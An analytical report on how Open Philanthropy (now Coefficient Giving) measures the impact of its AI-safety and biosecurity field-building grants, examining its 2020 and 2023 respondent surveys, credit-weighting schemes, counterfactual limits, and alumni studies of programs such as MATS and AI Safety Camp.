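# How Open Philanthropy Credits Field-Building Programs for People in Priority Global Catastrophic Risk Roles

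## What is Open Philanthropy trying to measure, and why does it look at people in roles?

Open Philanthropy is a funder and philanthropic adviser that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its largest funding partner is the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Its causes include malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform. One division works on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines as risks of severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale. The division concentrates on advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

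Most teams in that division pay for work on the risks themselves, such as safety research or policy analysis. The capacity-building team pays for programs that bring people into such work and support them in it. The results are hard to observe because a grant to a student group, for example, succeeds only if somebody takes an important job some years later and does it well. In 2020 and again in 2023, the team tried to find out whether this happens by surveying people who held such jobs, or seemed likely to, and asking how they had got there.

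### The team and its grants

Claire Zabel took over the area in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had run it part-time. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, described the team's goal as growing and supporting the pool of people who could work on longtermist priorities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. The team was also called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and by October 2023 it had become Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Capacity Building. The whole division dropped the word "longtermism" around then. Staff explained in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer thread, that people don't need to be longtermists to work on AI or biological risks,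 and that the new name implied no particular change of strategy. So the "longtermist priority work" in the 2020 survey and the "GCR work" in the 2023 survey probably cover much the same jobs.

The programs include university groups, conferences, workshops, courses, fellowships, career advice, shared offices, online forums, books and videos. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to have more impact with their careers. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) gives new researchers mentors and a period of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley. It began as a side project of some students around Stanford, and the funder made a first grant of $250,000 to it in 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people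 each and admits 4–7% of applicants.

The line between field-building and direct work is blurry. In its call for AI capacity-building proposals, Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to fund an academic lab's research in general through that program, but might well fund a training scheme the same lab hosted.

The team's spending has grown quickly. According to Zabel, it committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By March 2022, it had already committed over $65 million for that year. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that it gave over $150 million in 2025, with 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity. For 2026, Coefficient Giving's hiring announcement includes only a total for the whole division, around $1 billion.

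### From a grant to a lower risk

The reasoning behind such a grant has several steps, and each can fail separately:

1. The funder makes a grant.
2. The grant allows a program to run, or to run at a larger size.
3. Somebody who comes into contact with the program changes their career plans.
4. That person takes a priority role, meaning a job that the funder and its advisers judge important for reducing these risks.
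5. Their work in the role makes a catastrophe less likely.

Marius Hobbhahn's career is a fairly clear example of one program making a difference, though other influences mattered too. He was one of several people Bergal asked about their paths, and she concedes that she cherry-picked them to some extent. In his first week of university, someone gave him a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He later did safety research on the side with a personal grant, paused his PhD, went through MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. He told Bergal that Apollo definitely would not exist without MATS. He also credited the personal grant, early acquaintances who took AI safety seriously, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who urged him to try, and the donors who gave Apollo its starting capital.

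The surveys measure the link between a program and a career. They start with people in or near priority roles and work backwards to what influenced them. They don't measure the link between a grant and a program, since a respondent can hardly know whether a course would have found other funding. They also don't measure the link between a role and the risk, so the team relied on judgment for that. In 2020 it asked advisers which people had especially valuable careers ahead of them, then gave each respondent a "respondent weight", a number for the rough altruistic value of that person's career.

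Much of the disagreement about capacity building concerns this last link. Bergal accepts that programs can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to broad audiences, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or empowering people who make the field worse, but she thinks the benefits have been considerably larger. One reader commented under her post that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely, a result of earlier efforts of this kind, and that if those count, the work as a whole has probably been strongly net negative. Another replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits as broadly too, including a long public record of concern about the problem. Career histories can't settle this disagreement, because a respondent may be right about what led them to a job at an AI company and the job may still be bad for the world.

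Open Philanthropy looks at roles partly because the alternatives come too early or too late in the chain. Attendance figures would be easier to collect, but they come before anyone knows whether a career has changed. Lower risk comes too late, and a catastrophe that does not happen leaves little to count. Zabel also thought that most of the relevant projects were short of suitable people, so her team aimed to produce more of them. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey with Zabel, thought its roughly 200 respondents were a substantial fraction of all the people of the kind it was after. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose argued that something only five respondents found important would still be worth knowing about, because each of them represented so much expected value. If successes are that rare and valuable, it makes some sense to start with them.

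### The multiplier argument

The case for putting money and talent into recruitment rests on what Bergal calls the multiplier effect. If a person spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life, the friend's career adds far more than the recruiter could have done directly in that time. The recruiter comes close to doubling their own lifetime impact.

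Let a full career of direct work be worth *V*. Suppose the recruiter gives up a fraction *c* of their own career to recruit a friend, and doing so raises the probability that the friend takes up the work by *p*. The expected gain is *pV* and the loss is *cV*, so the argument holds only if *p* is greater than *c*. Somebody who gives up one year out of forty needs to raise the friend's chances by more than 2.5 percentage points, or by more than 5 points if the friend would be only half as good. If success is certain, the two careers together are worth (2 − *c*)*V*, which is why Bergal says "almost" a factor of 2.

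*p* is an increase in probability, so a friend who was going to join the field anyway adds nothing to the sum, even if they remember the conversation fondly. The simple version also assigns no value to whatever the friend would otherwise have done. A commenter on Bergal's post objected to this, asking why people with a decade's experience in homelessness or public health should leave that work for AI safety.

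One of Bergal's two premises concerns the value of the direct work that a recruiter gives up, and she says she has no rigorous way to compare it with capacity building. She thinks many recent hires at the larger AI safety organizations could found or help start capacity-building organizations, and would do more good that way. Her colleagues and contacts mostly agree that capacity building deserves more people, but the comparison is more complicated than the algebra suggests, because direct work can also bring people into the field. Zabel observed in 2022 that a good piece of research can open up questions for other researchers, and that a new organization creates jobs and makes progress look possible. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Bergal that he would put more emphasis on capacity building by people who are also doing direct work. If that is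 right, *c* is smaller than it looks for some people, and others can do some of both kinds of work.

The other premise is that persuading similarly able people is feasible. It could fail if careers depend on accidents that no program can influence. Bergal's main systematic evidence against that possibility is that a majority of the 2023 survey respondents named something her team funded among their most important influences. This is decent evidence that *p* is above zero for some programs, but much weaker evidence of how large *p* is. Estimating its size would require knowing about people the same programs reached but did not influence, and the respondents are mostly success stories.

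### Why the team stopped counting money

Foundations often report how much they have given away. Zabel did too, but warned that "money moved" can mislead. Even among grants that were good enough to make, she thought the top tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. On that estimate, $5 million of the best grants would do at least as much good as $50 million of the weakest, though a chart of annual spending would show the second amount as ten times larger. She still reported spending because the figures were easy to produce and, she thought, mostly tracked growth in the projects she cared about. She considered the time of capable people who shared the team's aims scarcer than money.

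By then the survey evidence had helped to change how the team spent its time. Zabel had previously spent much of hers judging whether opportunities met the "bar", the level of expected impact at which the funder will fund something. The 2020 survey, along with some unpublished analysis, suggested that existing grantees were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. Enough respondents credited those projects, including without being prompted with names, that she came to expect most similar grants to meet the bar, so further checking would seldom change a decision. The team therefore shifted time from evaluating opportunities to creating them, through open calls for outreach projects, undergraduate scholarships, early-career funding and grants for developing university courses. She expected some of these to achieve less per dollar than a grant to an organization like 80,000 Hours,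 but more per hour of scarce staff time.

The survey was only one reason for this decision. Zabel also cites her growing familiarity with the grantees (a fifth evaluation of the same organization yields much less new information than the first) and a large increase in available money, which made weaker opportunities more likely to be worth funding. But the survey's accuracy matters more because the team used it as a reason to scrutinize grants less. If respondents gave the team's grantees too much credit, that error would have weakened one of the checks that might have caught it. Zabel's only regret was not making the change sooner, though in the same post she worried about a pull towards whatever is measurable and impressive.

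### What is public about the measure

There is no official list of priority roles. In the methodology for its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy calls "longtermist priority work" a loose term for whatever work its longtermist staff saw as high-priority. This mostly meant AI risk, biosecurity, and building up the effective altruism community and related communities. Because community building is included, someone whom a program draws into recruiting counts as a success even before they have recruited anyone.

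The test for inclusion was about people more than jobs. Advisers were to recommend someone if they would personally spend at least a few hours a year to give that person a substantial but not exceptional amount of help. They also had to be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to prevent the person from being "magically blocked" from ever working in the field. Rose and Zabel expected advisers to interpret this test quite differently. Bergal describes the 2023 respondents only in general terms, as people doing impactful GCR work or relatively likely to do so. They included employees of AI labs, staff at key technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers.

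Credit is the share of a career outcome that a survey assigns to an influence, such as an organization, book, group or forum. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. While the credit for a career must add up to 100%, the counterfactual impacts can add up to more or less. Suppose a student takes two courses, either of which would have been enough to bring her into the field. An even split gives each course half the credit, but removing either one would have changed nothing, so each has zero counterfactual impact. If she needed both courses, removing either would have kept her out of the field, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100%, for a total of 200%.

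In its 2020 questionnaire, Open Philanthropy asked respondents what had raised their expected positive impact above the "default outcome" for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. This default is a baseline of sorts, but it covers a person's whole life, so someone could be far above it even if no single program was necessary for getting there.

The CEO's letter, the 2023 staff thread, and Bergal's post contain no running count of people placed in priority roles, no stricter definition of such a role, and no survey later than 2023. The closest figure is in the letter, which cites a report by MATS that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure shows where one program's participants ended up, whereas the surveys start with people in the field and look at how they got there.

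The team considers the surveys alongside other evidence. Rose described the 2020 results as one of many types of evidence that fed into its models of what was having an impact. Staff wrote in the 2023 thread that they review grants' track records when they come up for renewal and spend a lot of time keeping up with the field. Bergal also cites many individual conversations with people working on AI risk.

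## How does the survey turn careers into credit, and what has it found?

Rose and Zabel ran the first survey between September and November 2020. They invited 242 people, and 217 answered. A response rate of about 89% is very high for a questionnaire that took about three hours. The $200 that Open Philanthropy offered each respondent, to keep or donate, probably helped. In the same year, the research group Rethink Priorities ran a much broader survey of the effective altruism community, which took about 20 minutes and drew roughly ten times as many people. Rose and Zabel wanted more detail from fewer people, including life stories and frank opinions of particular organizations.

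### Choosing and weighting the respondents

The team asked well-connected people in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building to recommend names, and Zabel then applied her own judgment to their lists. Some of these advisers worked at organizations that the questionnaire covered. Invitees typically had careers that the advisers considered valuable, and knew the community well enough not to find long personal questions from a funder odd. The team also wanted "recent" people, meaning those whose careers it or its advisers had come to think much more highly of since mid-2017, because it hoped to compare programs' recent work. This only partly worked, since respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average.

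Many respondents did not yet have a priority role. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted them by the work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term, and put many in an "unsure/unclear" group, partly because they were young. Some people in that group might never do longtermist work. A program could therefore earn credit for a career that had barely started, based on a forecast of that career's value. The respondents were also academically unusual, as 61% had studied or were studying at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

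Staff recorded the forecast as a respondent weight. They took résumé details and career plans from the survey responses. One adviser then gave a number to each of the 217 people, in most cases without knowing much about them, and other advisers entered their own numbers where they disagreed. Staff normalized and averaged the numbers. The weights can be added together, so two people with weight *X* represent as much expected altruistic value as one person with weight 2*X*. Most people got less than 100, and a few got far more. Six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it all got the same weight, so the team did not have to rank its colleagues.

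Open Philanthropy stressed how rough these numbers were. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they'd had more time to do impressive things. The lowest weights were the least certain, so the team repeated its analysis without anyone weighted 25 or below, about 30% of the sample. The main findings hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because dropping people with little weight was unlikely to change a weighted result much, and the check would not have revealed a mistake about one of the few people with very large weights.

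### Four measures of credit

The questionnaire began with open questions. Respondents wrote a short account of how they had come to the work, then listed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected impact above the default for their peers. The instructions encouraged them to look beyond effective altruism and to leave counterfactuals for later. They then picked the four factors that had mattered most. (About 20 people who tested an early version picked five, and the team kept their extra votes.)

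In a later part, respondents saw a table of 34 influences that the team had chosen in advance: organizations, works such as books and blogs, and discussion platforms such as forums and local groups. They rated how each one had affected them and named the three that had helped most. From all this, Open Philanthropy calculated four measures:

- Share of top-factor listings: how often respondents picked an influence as one of their top four factors, divided by all the top factors that anyone picked, including answers like "my mom".
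- Share of respondents mentioning an influence: the percentage who brought it up anywhere in their free-text answers to the open questions, whether or not it made their top four.
- Share of impact points: the points an influence earned from the ratings in the table, divided by the points that all influences earned.
- Share of top-three listings: how often respondents picked an influence as one of the three most helpful in the table, divided by all such picks.

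Each measure also has a weighted version. A listing from someone with weight 40 then counts as 40 listings, and the denominator grows accordingly.

Ryan Kidd's career illustrates the difference between the first two measures. Kidd, who directs MATS, ranked his influences for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. His top four were his university's effective altruism group, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, Icecone (a 2022 workshop on AI risk) and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk. If he had given these answers in the survey, each of the four would have received one top-factor listing. A MATS reading group came fifth, so it would have counted as a mention but not a top-factor listing, even though Kidd said it led to the research stint that started his career.

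Staff also had to decide what each free-text answer referred to. If someone wrote "Reading X and Y", X and Y got half a listing each. If that respondent had a weight of 40, each would get 20 weighted listings. When people listed career coaching from 80,000 Hours, the team usually gave half to the organization and half to the coach. It also split credit evenly between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, for programs they ran jointly. Anna Salamon of CFAR had recommended that split.

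Impact points instead depend on how respondents rated each influence. "Slightly helped" is worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the matching options for hindrance are worth −1, −3 and −10. If a respondent chose more than one rating for the same influence, the team took the average. Someone who said a forum had both helped and slightly hindered them would contribute (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point.

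Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of respondent *i*, and let *r*ᵢⱼ be the value of that person's rating of influence *j*. Then:

weighted share of influence *j* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢₖ

The numerator is the influence's net points. The denominator is the sum of the net points of every influence *k*, including any that respondents wrote in. Setting every weight to 1 gives the unweighted share.

The team let each respondent use "helped a lot" at most three times, to make people's answers more comparable. But it didn't limit the milder ratings, so generous respondents still give more points. Someone who says that three influences "helped a lot" and leaves the rest blank gives 30 points. If they also tick "helped" for ten others, they give 60. The measure divides up a common pool of points, and the careers of generous respondents add more to that pool for reasons unrelated to the careers' weight.

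### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose ten respondents, each with a weight of 1, say program A "helped", and one respondent with a weight of 5 says program B "helped a lot". Nobody rates anything else, and everyone also mentions their program in the open questions.

| Measure | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Impact points, unweighted | 30 (75%) | 10 (25%) |
| Impact points, weighted | 30 (37.5%) | 50 (62.5%) |
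| Respondents mentioning it, unweighted | 10 of 11 (91%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Respondents mentioning it, weighted | 10 of 15 (67%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The weights move Program B ahead of Program A on impact points. A still leads on mentions, because its ten people of weight 1 count for more than B's one person of weight 5. B's lead on impact points also depends on the rating scale, which makes "helped a lot" worth more than three times as much as "helped". If the three ratings were worth 1, 2 and 3 points instead, A would have 20 weighted points and B only 15.

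It's hard to say which scale is right, and Open Philanthropy accepts that people might disagree with its choice. It advises giving the four measures about equal weight, and preferring the weighted versions if one cares about impact on the world and trusts its estimates of people's careers. This seems a sensible default, but the four measures aren't independent checks on each other, because the same people answered all the questions and any error in the weights affects every weighted measure.

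### What the 2020 respondents credited

Respondents listed 867 top factors. About 38% were specific people, or organizations, works and platforms of the kind in the team's table. About another 11% were vaguer but clearly came from effective altruism or adjacent ideas, such as "conversations with EAs". After allowing for named people with no connection to the movement, Open Philanthropy estimated that about 45–50% of the factors were clearly linked to these ideas. The rest included supportive families, open-minded temperaments and medical school.

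Nearly half is a large share for one movement when respondents could also credit their upbringing and character, even if they knew what the survey was about. But the answers varied so much that an organization could rank high with few listings. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford, came third, fourth and fifth on unweighted top-factor listings. Fewer than 16 respondents listed each of them, so a handful of different answers could have changed the order.

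Among the 34 influences in the table, organizations got 60–70% of the credit, written works and other content 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. Direct contact with particular people can be included only when using top-factor listings. With it included, organizations get roughly 40%, individuals 30%, content 15%, and groups and platforms 10%. Some individuals got as much credit as whole organizations through advice and introductions alone.

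A funder can't easily make a grant for a good conversation, but it can pay for places where such conversations happen. Bergal thinks hosting these conversations is one of the main ways that events and programs help newcomers. It also makes the two kinds of credit hard to separate, because someone who meets a future mentor at a conference might list the mentor, the conference or both.

The influences that did well on most of the measures were 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. Most of CEA's impact points came from its EA Global and EAGx conferences. Rose put OpenAI, CFAR and the online forum LessWrong in a second tier because their results depended more on the measure. OpenAI, for example, did much better with weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit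 their employer. Still, most influences that helped many respondents also helped many of those with the highest weights.

Before the survey, the team had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had achieved more than 100 times as much as the others. The answers suggested a flatter distribution. No influence got more than 10% of the impact points, and the best performers got about 40 times as many as the worst. The open questions also revealed no major influence that the team had overlooked. The closest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which mattered to only a few people.

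This is good evidence against one or two programs being responsible for nearly everyone, but weaker evidence about how much programs differ in value. If one program mattered 100 times as much to somebody as another did, they could record a ratio of at most ten to one on the rating scale. A list of 34 well-known influences also leaves out most of the efforts that achieved very little. And the scores aren't adjusted for size or cost, so an organization with 40 times the points of another and 100 times its budget would be the worse buy.

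Respondents seldom reported harm. For all but a few influences, less than 10% of the impact points were negative, so leaving out the negative points would have made little difference. The team separately asked how people felt about each influence and encouraged criticism even if it was only a gut feeling. Ten of the 34 influences had links to the rationalist community, a movement around LessWrong that aims to improve human reasoning. These drew negative reactions more often on average, though some still had a high net impact. The sample probably missed anyone whom an influence had put off completely.

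Local groups were at or near the top of the weighted results from the open questions, so the team looked at them in more detail. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a group, and together they mentioned 66 groups. University groups earned 64% of all groups' impact points unweighted and 76% weighted, which Open Philanthropy summarized as roughly 65–75%. Groups at just four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) earned 44% of the points unweighted and 53% weighted.

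These are large shares of a fairly small total. Local groups together counted as one of the 34 influences, none of which got more than 10% of the impact points, so university groups can't have had much more than 8%. The four leading universities also had older groups than some of their peers, and supplied many of the respondents. A fair number of respondents had founded or helped run the group they credited, and some said this was an important part of how it had helped them. In 8 of the 155 cases, staff used their judgment to change a respondent's rating, for example from "helped" to "slightly helped", because it didn't fit the rest of their story.

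### What changed in 2023

The team ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. It found them in a more ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves. The survey again asked for the four most important influences without suggesting names. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of respondents listed at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The table below shows some individual results. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes everyone listed four influences, for a total of 1,316.

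| Influence | Respondents listing it | Share of respondents | Approximate share of listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | 6% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | 5% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% | 3% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% | 0.5% |

The same 82 answers can work out to a quarter or a sixteenth, depending on the denominator. The 2023 figures are shares of respondents, while the top-factor figures from 2020 are shares of listings, so the two are not directly comparable. The 60% from 2023 therefore can't be read as a rise from the 45–50% of 2020. If every respondent listed four things, and each person in that 60% listed one funded program, funded programs would make up only 15% of the listings. If those people listed only funded programs, the share would be 60%. The 2020 figure also covers anything with a clear link to effective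 altruism or adjacent ideas, including friends and books that the team never funded.

The categories also changed. The conferences counted towards CEA in 2020 but had their own row in 2023, so the fact that only six people listed CEA itself in 2023 does not mean CEA had collapsed. The rankings are somewhat easier to compare than the percentages. On the open questions, local or university groups and 80,000 Hours ranked at or near the top both times.

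MATS did poorly for a program the funder now treats as one of its successes. But the survey answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so they are weak evidence of its effect today.

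## Can the surveys show what a program caused, and soon enough to be useful?

If someone in a priority role says that a fellowship helped them a lot, the funder learns that the fellowship was part of a successful career, but not whether that career would have gone much the same way without it. The surveys are weak on this point mainly because the team chose respondents by how their careers had turned out.

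### Who is missing

Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". They include very little information about people who started towards longtermist work and then left, or who might have started under other conditions. Two courses with ten grateful former students each in the survey would get the same score, even if one had taught 40 people and the other had taught 1,000 and put 50 of them off the subject for good.

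To estimate an effect, the team would need to know how much a program raises the chance that someone takes a priority role:

effect = P(role | program) − P(role | no program)

The surveys give something closer to P(program | role), the share of people in or near such roles who came through the program. Neither survey included equally able classmates who went into other careers, so that share has no comparison group. Suppose a quarter of the people in or near these roles had belonged to a university group. If a quarter of those classmates had too, membership would predict nothing. If only 2% had, membership would strongly predict being in or near such a role, although people who join these groups may already be interested in the work.

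Recruitment made this worse in 2023, because the team found some respondents through organizations that do capacity building. People whom a training program recommends are more likely to have attended it, so the finding that 60% of respondents credited something the team funded is probably too high as an estimate for the whole field. One commenter on Rose's post pointed out that each respondent rated many items, so the data had more statistical power than you might expect from 217 people. That reduces random error, but neither it nor a larger sample would correct for the people the survey missed.

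### A funder asking about its own programs

Open Philanthropy could identify respondents to the 2020 survey, though they could send particular comments through a separate anonymous form. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was interested in effective altruism and related ideas, which may have led them to think of those influences even when answering open questions.

Open Philanthropy's own ranking is the clearest warning sign. It came first or second on the measures that prompted respondents with a list of names, but 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones. Rose suggested mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's ranking. Some respondents may have credited the funder out of politeness, and others may have credited it for programs it paid for, which would count the same help twice. Local groups showed the opposite pattern, ranking first or tied for first on the weighted unprompted measures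 and fourth or seventh on the prompted ones, so politeness can't explain all the differences between the two kinds of question.

Individuals were inconsistent too. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had named an organization, work or discussion platform among their top four factors, but later passed over it in favor of one that hadn't made their top four. Rose suspected that people sometimes answer "do I like this organization?" instead of "did this organization help me?" But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten, so the unprompted answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

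The team's main response was to give its four measures about equal weight and treat the results as one input among many. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal adds that the team tries to correct for some of the biases when it uses the 2023 data, but doesn't describe the corrections. These steps seem reasonable, though averaging the measures only protects against the quirks of a particular question, not against a bias that affects all four, such as one from the choice of respondents.

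Respondents to the 2020 questionnaire also read that later questions would cover replaceability, including whether another event would have had a similar impact. None of the four measures uses the answers to those questions. The measures record how important something seemed to respondents, which can be very different from how much effect it had.

### When credit and causation come apart

A funder can overpay for two programs that each look worthwhile, because their counterfactual impacts can add up to more than one career. Suppose Ana takes a priority role only because a student group interests her in the subject and a fellowship then trains her. If the group will run regardless, a funder considering the fellowship is right to count her whole career. But the funder would be wrong to count her whole career for both grants and add up the results. If her career is worth $100,000 to the funder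 and each program costs $70,000 per person like her, each grant looks good separately, but together they cost $140,000, which is more than her career is worth to the funder.

Ben takes two courses, either of which would have been enough to bring him into the field, and he sincerely credits both. The funder could stop paying for either course without losing him, but it would lose him if it stopped paying for both.

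Chloe would have entered the field anyway and worked in it for ten years, but a program gets her there six months earlier. If every year of her work is worth the same, the program adds six months to ten years of work, or about 5%. She might still name the program as one of her top four influences, and it would then get the same unweighted listing as Ana's fellowship.

Real careers mix these cases. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that she may have started taking AI safety seriously about six months sooner because there were people at Oxford who already thought about it. This also led her to a summer fellowship, so the full effect could be larger than the initial speed-up. Julian Hazell, also at Coefficient Giving, credits a career grant from the funder and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, with making him useful much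 faster, but he thinks he would probably have ended up in the field regardless.

Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research is more like Ana. He called Harvard's AI safety student group "fairly counterfactual" for him. He thought he probably wouldn't have got his current job without a hot tub conversation with Redwood's chief executive at a retreat for the group, and that an internship at Redwood was also necessary. All three claims could be true. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that once he had a job at Anthropic, a good mentor and a research area that suited him, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in AI safety, so further help would have made little difference.

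These accounts are more informative than a list of names because people explain what each influence did. But they are still guesses about what would have happened without those influences, and Brewer and Hazell work for the funder whose programs are under discussion.

The same problem arises when programs report their successes. MATS lists Apollo Research among the startups its alumni co-founded. The organizers of AI Safety Camp, a part-time program in which small teams try out research projects, list two Apollo founders among the program's alumni. Both programs may have mattered, but anyone who adds up their reports will count Apollo twice.

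### Following participants forwards

Another approach is to track where everyone a program admitted went, including the people who left, which at least gives a denominator. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Chris Clay found a similar preliminary figure in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships. Over 10% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so several programs could often claim credit for the same person.

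Alumni surveys also have gaps. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, 72 people (46%) answered. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The true share among all alumni of those programs could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

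The most recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and advises treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. The share of respondents working at AI safety organizations is unclear. A table covering 106 of them puts it at 83–100% in every cohort, while the accompanying text gives 50–80% or more.

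Even a complete count would mix the effect of the program with the quality of the people it picks. MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so its alumni would probably do well even if the program taught them nothing. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests they were already strongly committed. But 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That is some evidence of an effect, though "possibly" could mean a small chance or a large one.

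Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) tried harder to separate the two. The camp's organizers commissioned it, and two of Arb's directors were alumni, though Sam Holton investigated independently. Holton looked for people whose first publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp, excluding work from the camp project. He then removed those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, and compared the result with a survey.

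| How Arb counted a new researcher | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First relevant publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Same, without people who had earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Survey respondent called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Same, assuming the camp was pivotal for no one else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The highest figure for the program is 13 times the lowest. Arb settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The 8% is more believable than a raw placement rate because it excludes people who were clearly heading into the field already. But some of the remaining eight might have published without the camp, and the method would not count anyone who went into policy or operations and never published.

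### Why credit can't rank value for money

For a grant decision, the useful quantity is the extra value a program produces per extra dollar it needs. Survey credit is at best a rough guide to that extra value. It also covers everything a program has done so far, while the funder is deciding whether to give more money now. For example, a famous book may deserve a lot of credit for past careers, but more funding may buy little except more copies.

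Arb estimated that the camp cost $60,000 to $300,000 for 100 participants, depending on the version. If 5–10% of them became researchers, each new researcher cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb preferred the middle of that range, $12,000–30,000. For comparison, it estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported work on AI risk, spent about $80,000 a year on a typical AI safety researcher.

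The camp looks cheap by comparison, but someone still has to pay the new researcher. If the same funder pays, the value of recruiting that researcher depends on how much better their project is than the one it displaces. Programs at different stages also depend on each other. The camp works with people near the start of their careers, so its low cost per recruit may depend on later programs that train those people and employers that hire them.

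Commenters on Arb's assessment converted its estimate into quality-adjusted research years. At $30,000 per new researcher and ten years of work each, a million dollars yields about 333 research years. With a 20% annual discount, each researcher's ten years count as only about 4.5. The total falls to about 75, with no change in the facts about the camp, if only half the recruits are also assumed to become scientists and the engineers' contributions are ignored.

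### What rejected applicants would add

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 training programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison group of any kind. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had internally investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hadn't published the investigations. The funder may therefore know more than outsiders, who can't check its work.

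Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. If scores are noisy near the cutoff, the two groups should be about equally able, and later differences between them are probably due to the program. Suppose that 18 months later, 70% of those who narrowly got in have safety jobs, compared with 50% of those who narrowly missed out. A placement report would show 70% for the program, but the comparison suggests the program raised the chance of such a job by 20 percentage points.

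Small samples are a serious problem. With 100 people on each side, the 95% margin of error around that 20-point difference is about 13 points. With 15 on each side, it is about 34, so the study couldn't distinguish a very useful program from a useless one. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across programs for this reason.

Rejected applicants would also be an imperfect comparison group. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to a recent cohort had applied before, so some of the people MATS rejects may get in later. Others will join a different fellowship. Both would make a program look less effective than it would if the comparison group had no training. Rejection can also discourage people, as Yale EA suspected of applicants to its own fellowship, and that would make a program look more effective than it is.

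Some commenters thought the design would miss what matters most. Someone who had worked on ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A study of borderline applicants gives little information about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but Chloe's 5% could still be worth a lot if her career is exceptional.

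Kidd's main objection was that MATS aims to speed people into AI safety careers and does not need to be the sole reason they get hired. A comparison could account for this by measuring the time to a first role, but it couldn't show whether an employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. If the employer would have, the program has mostly changed who holds the job. Finding that out means asking employers about their other candidates.

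### How old is the evidence?

Rose estimates that most of the effects in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018. The 2023 survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. Bergal warns against treating the 2023 results as up to date. When she used them in March 2026 to argue for more capacity building, even the effects from 2022 were more than three years old.

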